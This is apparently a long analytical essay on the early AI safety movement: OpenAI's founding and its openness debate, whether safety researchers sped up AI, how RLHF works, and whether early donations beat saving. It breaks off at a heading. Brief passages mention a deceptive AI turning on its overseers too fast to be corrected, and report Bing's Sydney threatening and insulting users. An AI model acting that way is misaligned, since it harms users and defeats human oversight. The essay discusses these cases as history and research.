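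1. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first.
2. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race.
3. The hope is therefore that the race will be unfair, because the best researchers see the danger and join Dr. Good.
4. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download them, skip the testing and switch the machine on.

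Openness therefore lets the most careless developer in the world set the pace. It also removes any advantage careful people gain from being more talented, which was what early safety researchers had mainly hoped for.

Alexander granted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. Many groups would then have similar systems, and it would matter who owned them. But he thought a "hard takeoff" quite possible, in which a system goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond the human level in perhaps a month. That would leave hardly any time in which everyone could have their own AI. He also thought the founders' fear of monopoly made sense only if AI advanced too fast for governments to react, and in that case giving everyone the plans would be reckless. If AI advanced slowly, governments could break up a company that grew too strong, as they had threatened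 to do with Microsoft.

That dilemma is a little too simple, because a company could gain a dangerous amount of power over five or ten years while a government looked on or helped. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a direct reply to Alexander, Hibbard (2016) wanted the public to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. Hibbard also asked how much computing power the first human-level AI would need. If it needs a great deal, Dr. Amoral can't do much with a published paper unless he is very rich. OpenAI's founders discovered in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars.

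Safety researchers were divided, as Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *Clopen AI*, and many feared a concentration of power. Bostrom accepted in a paper on the subject that openness would make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI. But openness would also make the race closer, which would make it harder for the leader to stop and take precautions. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* pressed this second point, arguing that a credible rival made DeepMind more dangerous than it had been on its own, and that published results would help further rivals who might care less about safety.

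Alexander's objection reached the founders quickly. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk a link to the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Within an hour Sutskever had summarised Alexander's case accurately and conceded most of it, and Musk replied "Yup" to him. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

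OpenAI quoted this exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. The body of its post leaves out a parenthesis in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term, "for recruitment purposes". So the founders had an answer to Alexander, but they kept it mostly private while public openness helped them hire.

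They had been partly open about this. Karpathy had told Fan in December that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything and that its name was in that sense a misnomer. In his June plan, Altman had also called for ongoing discussion of what to publish. So although Alexander got them to state their policy, he probably didn't change it.

### A similar laboratory without the safety argument

In Karpathy's account, the safety argument played a modest part in OpenAI's founding. Brockman had left Stripe in 2015 and was considering a research-focused AI start-up. He asked around for the names of good researchers and brought them together. Altman, meanwhile, wanted Y Combinator to run research laboratories. Musk, who had long worried about AI, "jumped onboard" after many conversations, by which time, by this account, a laboratory was already forming.

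Karpathy joined too late to have seen all of this, and the emails contradict him on one point, because they show that Altman had approached Musk by May. Still, he is a good source on his own motives. He said he joined mainly because of the team. He put the chance of something "crazy and groundbreaking" happening at perhaps 1%, which was enough to make a corporate monopoly sound scary, but he considered biology a far more pressing danger. He might have joined an ordinary start-up with the same colleagues. Others cared more about the mission, or at least enjoyed it. On launch day, Altman reported that the team was joking that DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side.

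OpenAI's funding depended more heavily on the safety argument. If the $90 million from other donors includes Open Philanthropy's grant, Musk and Open Philanthropy together supplied about half of what the nonprofit raised. Open Philanthropy would not have given $30 million to an ordinary AI company. Musk's motives are less clear, because he might have paid to spite Page or to own the next great technology. But he had been warning publicly about AI since reading Bostrom, and it is hard to explain why he would fund a nonprofit if he expected AI to be just another useful product.

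Without the early field, Brockman would probably still have started something and Altman would probably have backed it, because deep learning was advancing fast and investors had noticed. The most likely result is a smaller commercial company with several excellent researchers, which Google or Facebook might well have bought, as Google had bought DeepMind and Hinton's company. An independent laboratory that openly aimed at AGI, with Musk's name and a supposed billion dollars behind it, probably would not have appeared before about 2018. After that, the technology's commercial promise would have made such a laboratory much easier to finance.

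The early field most clearly influenced OpenAI's legal form, since an ordinary start-up has no reason to put its technology under a charity's control. OpenAI did not keep that form because of the cost of the research. By the autumn of 2017 all the leading founders, including Musk, wanted a for-profit company, and OpenAI announced one in March 2019.

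## Whether the early movement speeded up AI

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, as Alton recalls in *The end is nigh*. Altman was trying to build AGI, so this was at least partly a compliment. Yudkowsky had spent about twenty years warning that nobody knew how to control AGI, and has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

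Others had made the charge before Altman did. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, relayed one version in a 2021 podcast interview, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. His friend Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, thought that one of the biggest effects of effective altruism's worry about AI was that it led to the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI generally. Berger thought the movement had hardly faced this possibility, though he did not say that Nielsen was right or that faster progress was clearly bad. He also worried more generally that if catastrophes are much easier to cause than to prevent, publicising them could do harm even if only one listener in a thousand wants to cause one.

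Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, makes the most detailed case that it did in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). Safety researchers planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. According to Ngo, they did the reverse, and helped all three leading companies towards AGI in the name of safety. He calls producing the opposite of one's stated goal "pessimization". He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he argues that people who reliably achieve the opposite of what they intend should not have much power.

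These critics are talking about several activities. Members of the movement spread the idea of AGI, helped companies to start, and later did research there that made AI more useful. The first two mostly date from 2015 or earlier, but nearly all of the research came afterwards.

### Ideas and companies

Fortune (2025) reports that Altman told Bloomberg it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to work on it. When an idea is that unpopular, a few people who take it seriously can make a large difference. But Altman has a reason to remember his own project as daring. Google also bought DeepMind in January 2014, so talk of AGI may have put off academics more than companies looking to buy AI startups.

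Most of the technical ideas came from people with no link to the early field. In an exchange with readers of his 2023 essay, Paul Christiano pointed out that ordinary researchers working on language at Google invented the transformer. Alec Radford at OpenAI then used it for generative pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text before being adapted to a task. That work also had nothing to do with alignment, though Radford's laboratory got much of its money because people feared AGI. The early field supplied motives, introductions and donors for the technology more than methods.

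The introduction to Peter Thiel in 2010 may have brought DeepMind forward by a few months to two years. The emails of 2015 suggest that an independent laboratory like OpenAI would otherwise have appeared around 2018 or later. According to Hagey, Thiel and Altman discussed DeepMind's progress, so helping DeepMind may also have helped prompt the founding of OpenAI.

Delaying one company delays AGI by less, however, because other laboratories keep working. The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and Altman's talent for raising money, could have started the race to build enormous language models. Ngo disagrees, because computing was getting cheaper and somebody else would eventually have tried it. That seems right, but it could easily have happened a year or two later. Google had the transformer from 2017 and still did not push language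 models hard until OpenAI had shown what they could do.

Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone to speed up AI is harder to defend than the claim that he was necessary. One reader of Christiano's essay gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started a company without the other. Each can claim all of the company's effect, so their claims add up to twice what happened. DeepMind similarly needed Hassabis, Legg and Luke Nosek, and OpenAI needed Altman, Sutskever and Musk. Yudkowsky could have been necessary to both companies and still have been one of a dozen necessary people.

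### Research at the companies

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's effort to scale up from its first GPT model to GPT-2 and GPT-3. One of his arguments was that alignment researchers needed a language model strong enough to discuss human values with. His colleague Geoffrey Irving, who had struggled to get the early models to obey instructions, remembered the team deciding, "let's just make the language models stronger". Ngo thinks someone interested only in capabilities would have done much the same.

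Irving then moved to DeepMind, whose leaders expected AGI to come from agents learning in virtual worlds and had paid little attention to GPT-2. By Mallaby's account, his arrival was decisive in turning DeepMind towards language models. Irving could not tell colleagues that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but he warned them that they were falling behind. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

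Some projects at OpenAI had a safety argument that looks weak in retrospect. WebGPT let a model browse the internet, and its supporters reasoned that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training method.

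Ngo saw some of these events himself. He admits that he joined OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power, and that he once voted down an essay criticising the safety community's silence about the company. But he often has to guess at what other people believed, and he has since withdrawn one accusation against Amodei. Christiano, whom Mallaby's book lists among those who favoured scaling up GPT-2, told Ngo that he had opposed it.

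The people who ran the field before 2015 are harder to blame for any of this, because the decisions came later, from people with new employers and much more money. Ngo himself dates the change of approach to about the time OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active, and he describes Amodei as still new to the field in 2016. MIRI, by contrast, began keeping its research private by default, partly for fear of speeding up capabilities.

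Still, the early field is partly responsible for what its recruits did later. Anyone who counts Christiano's later safety research as a benefit of LessWrong also has to count whatever he did to speed up AI as a harm. Recruitment can therefore do more harm than good.

### How human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best case for testing the charge, because safety researchers developed it and it was later used to train ChatGPT. A language model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it is given. If asked a question, it may reply with five more questions, as a web page might. RLHF trains the model to try to answer, usually in three steps.

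1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them. This step on its own is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many requests, and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score.
3. The language model writes more answers and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started, since it might otherwise discover strange answers that the reward model wrongly likes.

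In the usual version, the reward model learns scores, *r*, that fit this rule:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

People are equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores. If one answer scores two points more than another, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. Once the reward model predicts such choices well, it can score far more answers than people have time to read. The method also lets developers train for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can demonstrate.

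In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF, which he first wrote about in 2015, at the end of the early period. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an AI's action is good and a deceptive AI might turn on them too fast for them to correct it. But he thought more ambitious remedies would need the same machinery, including having AI systems help people judge work they couldn't check alone. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that it was practical.

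The first success was the 2017 experiment with pairs of video clips. An attempt that year with an older kind of language model did not look promising enough to scale up. Irving's team finished OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and Christiano's team then refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and colleagues turned the work into InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

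OpenAI reported that labellers, who judged the models' answers, preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In their view, the training apparently improved the answers more than making the model 100 times larger. Ngo uses the comparison as evidence that RLHF did much more for ChatGPT than supervised fine-tuning could have. The comparison supports this only if the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning, a claim Ngo adds in brackets to OpenAI's sentence. If the larger model was plain GPT-3, the result shows that some training on human examples and judgements is better than none, but doesn't establish how much RLHF added. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, also told Ngo that the result was probably inflated, because the small model had been trained to please the labellers.

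### Whether ChatGPT needed it

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. It was free and easy to use, and people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He argues that they would have noticed soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in a long exchange below the essay. He thought RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3, which the public had largely ignored, and ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers with offensive output, and RLHF gave developers finer control over such output.

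Two comparisons between models bear on the dispute. OpenAI had recently released two versions of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the later one had RLHF in the full sense, and Christiano considered the difference between them modest. One reader who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT obviously better, but another commenter on Christiano's essay noted that the two versions may also have learned from different data.

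The other comparison is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which threatened and insulted users in February 2023. Habryka took it as an example of how, without RLHF, a company gets a product too erratic to sell. Ngo makes the same argument and states as fact that Sydney had no RLHF, while Habryka relied on an outsider's guess. Another participant replied that the problem was Microsoft's poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways other models without RLHF did not.

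One participant in the same exchange suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but has a larger effect on how often it gives terrible ones. That fits most of the evidence. It also supports Habryka's position, because companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how badly it can behave. Hassabis, who had expected the method to fail, said something similar about Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that Irving's team trained with it, concluding that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

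Christiano's better argument is that somebody would have built RLHF systems anyway. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have been persuaded not to build them. He added that in the year and a half or more after GPT-3, no laboratory without ties to the same group of people had built an RLHF system.

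Habryka also recalled that people used to defend RLHF research by saying it might not happen without them. If it was bound to happen soon, the early work did little harm but also little good. Christiano said he had always expected others to do it in time, but that doing it sooner mattered because researchers could then start on the next problem. He conceded that this next stage was delayed. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers before a human judge, to start working on fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Ngo thinks the promised next step more or less never came. On that record, the early work improved safety less than Christiano had hoped, even if it also speeded up AI less than his critics fear.

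### Days, weeks or months

Christiano and Habryka then estimated how much ChatGPT had sped up AI. Habryka guessed that it had added about $10 billion to yearly investment in AI, or 2% to 5% of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. If progress is proportional to investment, an extra 2% to 5% in one year makes later advances arrive one to two and a half weeks sooner. Christiano guessed less than a week for a rise lasting a single year, and one to two weeks for a general rise of that size. He estimated the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks.

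Habryka thought a speedup of eight to sixteen weeks more likely. He reasoned that investment prompted by ChatGPT goes more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. He also allowed for a small chance that the race between Google and Microsoft would have a far larger effect. He was more worried about the number of competitors than about the speedup.

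In a later footnote, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days and made him one of the 100 people who most accelerated AI, though not one of the top ten. He also guessed that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, which is at least consistent with the estimate of a few days, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

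All these numbers are guesses, and Christiano had an obvious interest in low ones. But even Habryka's high estimate of the speedup from a product that drew in historic amounts of money was under four months. Any claim that safety-minded researchers brought AGI forward by many years has to rest on something much bigger than RLHF, most likely Amodei's push for scale. Christiano agreed that there was a stronger case against safety researchers for helping to train large language models than for RLHF.

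### What would have happened anyway

The strongest defence of the early movement is that AI was about to advance rapidly without it. The image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, which set off the competition for researchers, owed hardly anything to people worried about AGI. Clearer Thinking credits Danny Hernandez, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, with helping to show that the computing used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2017, or about 100,000-fold in total.

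Even with this growth, the early field may bear some responsibility for speeding up AI. Chips did not become nearly 100,000 times cheaper in five years, so most of the increase came from developers deciding to use more of them for longer. DeepMind did one of the largest runs at the end of the period, in which AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go. Cheap computing made large experiments possible, but someone still had to think they were worth funding.

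Christiano also argues that safety researchers probably account for a small part of AI's progress, because they were a small fraction of the people working on it and were mostly not trying to speed it up. Ngo replies that most other researchers were following whatever their employers and colleagues rewarded, so the few who took AGI seriously could steer large organisations, as Irving did at DeepMind. The evidence from 2018 to 2020 favours Ngo, because a handful of people persuaded two laboratories to commit to scaling while most of the field was working on other things.

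Several of Ngo's readers thought the outcome had a simpler explanation than bad character. Capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI systems were weak, and anyone who draws attention to AGI will inspire some listeners to build it. If they were right, a movement that made no mistakes might have had much the same record. This is a fair reply to the accusation of incompetence, but it strengthens the case against publicity because it implies the harm was foreseeable.

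The record is also lopsided because it leaves out ideas that researchers kept to themselves. One person who replied to Ngo described a retreat in early 2023 at which a small research group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. The group published none of these ideas and went back to theory. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Groups that show restraint tend to shrink while others tend to grow, so the movement's most visible members may not represent how most of it behaved.

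### Better leaders in exchange for less time

Another defence is that the movement speeded up AI but gave the world better leaders in return. On this view, without Yudkowsky's influence, AGI might have come from a hedge fund, or from a technology company whose executives had never considered that it could go wrong.

The leaders of the two best-known laboratories gave this view some support on 30 November 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A few hours earlier, Amodei had called for a speed limit on AI development. He announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next.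 It is hard to imagine the head of an ordinary software company doing this. But Landymore found it absurd that Altman should worry about a pace he was helping to set, and Ngo makes a similar criticism of Amodei, whose work at OpenAI helped to start the race that Anthropic now says it must run responsibly.

An invented example shows what such a trade would involve. Suppose that AGI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if nobody did any more safety work, and that the work people would otherwise have done could halve this to 10%. Now suppose that the early movement brought AGI forward by six months. To break even, it must have reduced the risk in some other way by

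months lost × percentage points of risk that each month's work would have removed

| Assumption about the lost months | Points of risk removed per month | Cut needed to offset six months |
|---|---|---|
| They resemble 2014, when the field was tiny | 0.01 | 0.06 points |
| Safety work reduces risk evenly over ten years | 0.083 | 0.5 points |
| All the reduction comes in the last year before AGI | 0.83 | 5 points |

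The figure for 2014 is arbitrary, and the other two come from spreading ten points over 120 months and over 12 months. If more careful leaders cut the risk by one point, that would make up for losing a hundred months like those of 2014, one year of steady work, or only about five weeks at the end. The calculation leaves out whatever people would gain from having a safe AGI sooner. Counting that gain would reduce the cut needed.

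How much any speedup mattered depends more on which months were lost than on how many. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. If ChatGPT brought those systems forward by a month along with everything else, researchers would have just as long to study them, and the world would have lost only an earlier month, when less of that work gets done.

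Christiano also thinks an early speed-up can lengthen the final stretch before transformative AI. Holding AI back for a while may create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power, money and easy improvements that developers can later exploit all at once. He would prefer the first transformative systems to cost $10 billion to train instead of $1 billion, because developers would then have less room to increase spending suddenly. If he is right, an early speed-up might need no offsetting benefit.

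Ngo distrusts this argument because it can justify almost anything. Work done earlier normally lets people do more later, so a speed-up slows progress in the end only if some other limit holds it back. Safety-minded people found reasons to push back each limit in turn, including algorithms, investment and the supply of researchers. Altman told Ngo that faster progress would reduce the computing overhang, then tried to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase it. If the early movement's main legacy is several companies that are afraid to fall behind, it will have shortened the final stretch, where in this example losing six months would add five points of risk.

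Amodei's postponement is a small test of whether careful leaders can regain some of that time. His six-week delay is slightly longer than the five weeks that a one-point cut in risk would gain at the end, but it delays AGI by six weeks only if Anthropic's competitors wait too.

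## Whether the money would have done more if saved

A donor who kept $100,000 in 2014 and earned 5% a year above inflation would have had about $180,000 to give away in 2026. Giving in 2014 was therefore the better choice only if a dollar did more good then than $1.80 would do in 2026, when people could see what advanced AI looked like.

The general rule needs two quantities. One is leverage, the expected good done by one more dollar of direct work, and the other is the yearly return on savings, *r*. Spending in year *t* beats saving until year *T* when

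leverage at *t* > leverage at *T* × (1 + *r*)^(*T* − *t*)

The last factor is the number of later dollars that each early dollar has to outdo.

| Money saved | At 5% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2015 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2014 to 2026 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 2005 to 2026 | 2.8 | 7.4 |

These hurdles look low. In 2025 one foundation's AI fund gave away about 185 times what the whole field had spent in 2014. If the value of an extra dollar fell in the same proportion, early spending would easily have done more than saving at either rate. Most of the disagreement is about whether the value fell that much.

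The rule also works only if savers eventually give. Peter Thiel seems to have stopped giving in 2015, so anything he had set aside for AI safety in 2010 might never have reached it. If a saver has a 50% chance of staying committed, the 3.1 in the table falls to about 1.6.

### What early work is good for

The FHI philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in July 2014, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. His reason for waiting is "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will matter. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that another danger was worse, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. MIRI's leaders concluded in 2024 that policy mattered more, after a decade spent mostly on research.

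Other kinds of work, such as changing direction, are worth more the sooner they happen. By 2003, Yudkowsky had realized that a superintelligence would not automatically be moral. That realization cost almost nothing, and it gave the Singularity Institute the problem it worked on from then on.

Improvements in how an organisation runs also bring benefits for longer if they come early, and the institute was slow to make them. In a comment below Karnofsky's 2012 critique, the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, admitted that before September 2011 nobody had made an explicit effort to use its free advertising on Google. He thought the institute, then twelve years old, was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

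Ord thought that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Nate Soares was reviewing textbooks on LessWrong in 2013 and running MIRI by 2015, so whatever drew him in probably produced work worth many times what it cost. But Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

Finally, some research has stages that must be done in order, so hiring more people later can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this point, and the history of RLHF gives some reason to doubt it. Paul Christiano sped up the early stage so that researchers could begin the next one, but they then had to wait for much larger models than he had expected. More labour in 2015 would not have shortened the wait, because the bottleneck was computing power.

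Ord guessed that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much in 2014 as later. If these rough guesses are right, the choice of work could matter far more than the return on savings. He recommended concentrating on growth and direction for about a decade and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. He made an exception for some early research, to win academic respect and keep the movement going, since few people stay for long with something purely abstract. On that view, MIRI's theorems were valuable partly because they attracted mathematicians.

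This advice depended on having plenty of time. Ord cited an FHI survey of 174 experts. The median date by which they saw a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among respondents who were in the top 100 AI researchers.

### Preparing for AI that comes soon

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted much of this but thought it neglected the possibility that AI comes early. In that case, only people already working on the danger could do anything about it. Because so few people would have worked on it, each extra year of effort would add more than if AI came late, when many others would have a chance to contribute. He suspected people would still avoid preparing for early AI, because anyone who spends twenty years preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening will probably look foolish at the end, and AI researchers of the time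 were already afraid of looking like cranks.

His model compares a little extra work for two cases, AI within 20 years ("soon") and AI in the 50 years after that ("later"):

value of work for soon ÷ value of work for later = (*p*ₛ ÷ *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ ÷ *n*ₗ) × (*w*ₗ ÷ *w*ₛ)

Here *p* is the chance of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and *w* is all the work people will have done by the time AI arrives. The median guesses from researchers at FHI were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work for the soon case therefore came out about three times as valuable, even though that case seemed only about a fifth as likely.

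A different version assumes that work attracts more work, and that the field keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives. The comparison then depends on the ratio of work already done on the two cases. The median guess for that ratio was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for the later case is worth about 50% more. Cotton-Barratt expected the true value to be somewhere between the results of the two versions. The guesses varied so much that using one colleague's numbers instead of another's could reverse the answer.

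Within three years of Ord's essay, FHI's opinions about timing had moved far enough to remove much of its case for putting off direct research. In 2017 Ord ran an exercise in which well-known FHI staff, himself included, drew curves of how likely AGI was by each date. He gave the results in reply to a post by Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The eight median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, but six were 2035 or earlier, and the middle of the group was 2034. That makes the soon case at least as likely as the later one. Replacing 0.22 with 1 raises the two answers to 15 and 3, so preparing for early AI now comes out ahead in both versions of the model.

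### Whether being small helped

Cotton-Barratt's formula also assumes that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of all the work done on it before AI arrives. An extra dollar of research is then worth *n* ÷ *w* whatever year it is spent in, because dollars from 2014 and 2026 count toward the same total. The field's tiny budget in 2014 therefore gives the early dollar no advantage. If Ord was right that early research is worth a tenth as much, saving until 2026 would have done 18 to 31 times as much good.

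Early research was worth more than the argument for saving implies. If AGI had arrived in 2020, donors who were still saving would have missed the chance to influence it. Researchers in 2026 also know that some obvious fixes for the shutdown problem don't work, because a few people had tried them by 2015.

The field's small size matters much more if early work attracts later work. Suppose people had spent $10 million on AI safety by the end of 2014, which is a guess, though MIRI alone had spent about $4.6 million since 2010. Another $100,000 would have made the total 1% larger. If all later growth came from earlier work, the field would have stayed 1% larger, which would have meant an extra $3.2 million from that one AI fund in 2025. The same $100,000 left in savings would have grown to $171,000 at 5%, or $285,000 at 10%. Attributing all later growth to earlier work is far too generous, since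 chatbots did a great deal to make the field grow, but even a tenth of the effect, $320,000, would have been more than either amount.

Most of the case for spending early therefore depends on the field's growth, which MacAskill counts as investment because recruits do their direct work later. If the early field mainly produced researchers and donors, the period offered a high return on investment, but its leverage, in MacAskill's sense, may have been quite low.

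### Recruits or AI shares

A donor in 2010 didn't need to care which label applied. The label is still useful for identifying the alternatives to spending on recruitment, which included investing in the stock market as much as funding later research.

Spending on recruitment seems to have done better than ordinary investments would have. In February 2011 the Singularity Institute told GiveWell that its visiting fellows programme, which cost about $15,000 a month, had almost paid for itself in donations. If so, the institute recruited people at almost no net cost. But this was its own estimate, and some of those donors might have given anyway.

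Buying AI shares was a much stronger alternative to spending. Founders Fund's first investment in DeepMind, about $2 million in early 2011, was more than the Singularity Institute spent in 2010 and 2011 together. Three years later the fund's stake was worth around $164 million, more than ninety times what the whole field spent in 2014. The fund had also invested in later rounds, so it made less than 82 times its investment, but it plainly did very well.

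Few donors could have bought shares in DeepMind. If a donor had instead bought publicly traded AI shares that rose a hundredfold between 2014 and 2026, a return of about 47% a year, a dollar given in 2014 would have had to do more good than $100 given in 2026. Hardly any research project of 2014 could have been expected to do that, although Ord's most optimistic figure for movement building would just about match it. But the donor would have had to choose those shares in 2014. Comparing a typical gift with the best shares of the period, picked in hindsight, makes giving look worse than it was.

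AI shares appeal to donors worried about AI because they rise most when the technology advances fastest, which is when the money is most urgently needed. But the same boom also makes other donors rich. In 2014, $100,000 was nearly 6% of everything the field spent. With a hundredfold return, it would have grown to $10 million, or about 3% of what the one AI fund gave away in 2025.

Saving also works best when other donors are spending. A large sum in 2026 is useful only if there are researchers to hire and some idea of what they should study, and early donors paid for much of that. One of them could have waited while the others built the field, but if all of them had waited, there would have been far fewer good places to send the money.

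### Judging from a success

People discuss the early AI safety field because it grew and because AI turned out to matter. A donor in 2005 could have chosen among many obscure groups with alarming predictions, most of which are now forgotten. Suppose ten of them looked equally promising, one returned a hundred times its cost, and the others returned nothing. The expected return on a gift to any one of them was ten times the gift. That is more than the donor would have gained by saving the money from 2005, even at 10% a year, which would have multiplied it by 7.4. With twenty such groups, the expected return drops to five times the gift, and saving at 10% would have been better.

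Nobody knows how many efforts were comparable to early AI safety work. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* made a start on finding them by looking for cases in which people began to act at least fifteen years before they expected a danger to arrive. The danger had to be new and hard to predict, with respected scientists mostly unconcerned and little chance to learn from trial and error. The response had to be of little use for any other problem. These conditions matter because some people had suggested that AI safety work meets them and that very few successful efforts do.

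AI Impacts lists four examples, all about nuclear weapons, and three of them involve the physicist Leo Szilard. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936. In 1939 and 1940 he pressed other physicists not to publish work that might help Germany. He and Albert Einstein also wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn of a German bomb and suggest that the United States build one. The fourth example is H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which depicted nuclear weapons before anyone had discovered the neutron.

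AI Impacts assesses how well these cases fit its conditions but not whether they worked, so they don't provide a success rate. Like the early AI safety field, they are also famous because the danger proved real. If someone had spent years from 1934 preparing for a technology that never arrived, historians would have had little reason to record it. AI Impacts points out that successes could be scarce because such efforts usually fail or because people rarely make them, and only the former would be a reason for pessimism.

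MIRI's mathematics fits the conditions of the comparison fairly well. Oddly, LessWrong probably had more influence but fits them badly, because most of Yudkowsky's essays were about reasoning in general and would have been useful to their readers even if AI had stalled. AI Impacts makes the same complaint about Wells's novel, which was worth writing whether or not it prevented anything.

MacAskill gives the example of smallpox eradication. Money spent on it in the 1970s did an enormous amount of good, but so much foreign aid had failed by then that he doubts a careful donor could have picked out the successes beforehand.

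### What a donor could have known in 2005 and 2012

In 2005 the arguments of Wiener and Good had been in print for about forty years, so a donor could have learned that AI might be dangerous. But a donor had much less reason to think the Singularity Institute could do anything about it. The institute was five years old and had abandoned its main project, a programming language, and LessWrong did not yet exist to attract people. A donor who gave then was betting on Yudkowsky personally. Thiel made that bet the following winter, and nobody could have predicted that it would lead, through the Singularity Summit, to DeepMind.

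A donor also had good reason to distrust anyone who claimed to be living at the decisive moment. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a minister in ancient China, who urged his ruler to conquer rival states because it was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". People notice what is happening around them more easily than what may happen later, and those who want action have a motive to exaggerate. MacAskill thinks this is a strong reason to doubt that we live at the most influential time in history. It is a weaker objection to giving in 2005, since the donor only had to believe a dollar would do more good then than a few dollars spent within the next twenty years.

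By 2011 donors could find out more. The institute told GiveWell that Jaan Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal of its ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. This was an excellent, quick test, but it could only show that the problem was real. A donor also needed to know whether the institute could solve it. A reader of GiveWell's blog had pointed out in 2010 that GiveWell's usual methods did not suit a problem like this, where even working out the right questions would be a big advance.

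In 2012 a donor could have read Karnofsky's critique and Muehlhauser's admission that much of it was right. That autumn, AlexNet gave the first strong sign of what kind of system advanced AI might be. A reasonable person might have concluded that the danger was real, that the institute was improving, and that in a few years it would be much clearer what to fund. MacAskill calculates that someone with a 60% chance of using money well should pass it on to a later person with an 80% chance, even if up to a quarter of its value is lost on the way. In this case, the money would have grown while it was saved.

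### Whether the field could have used more

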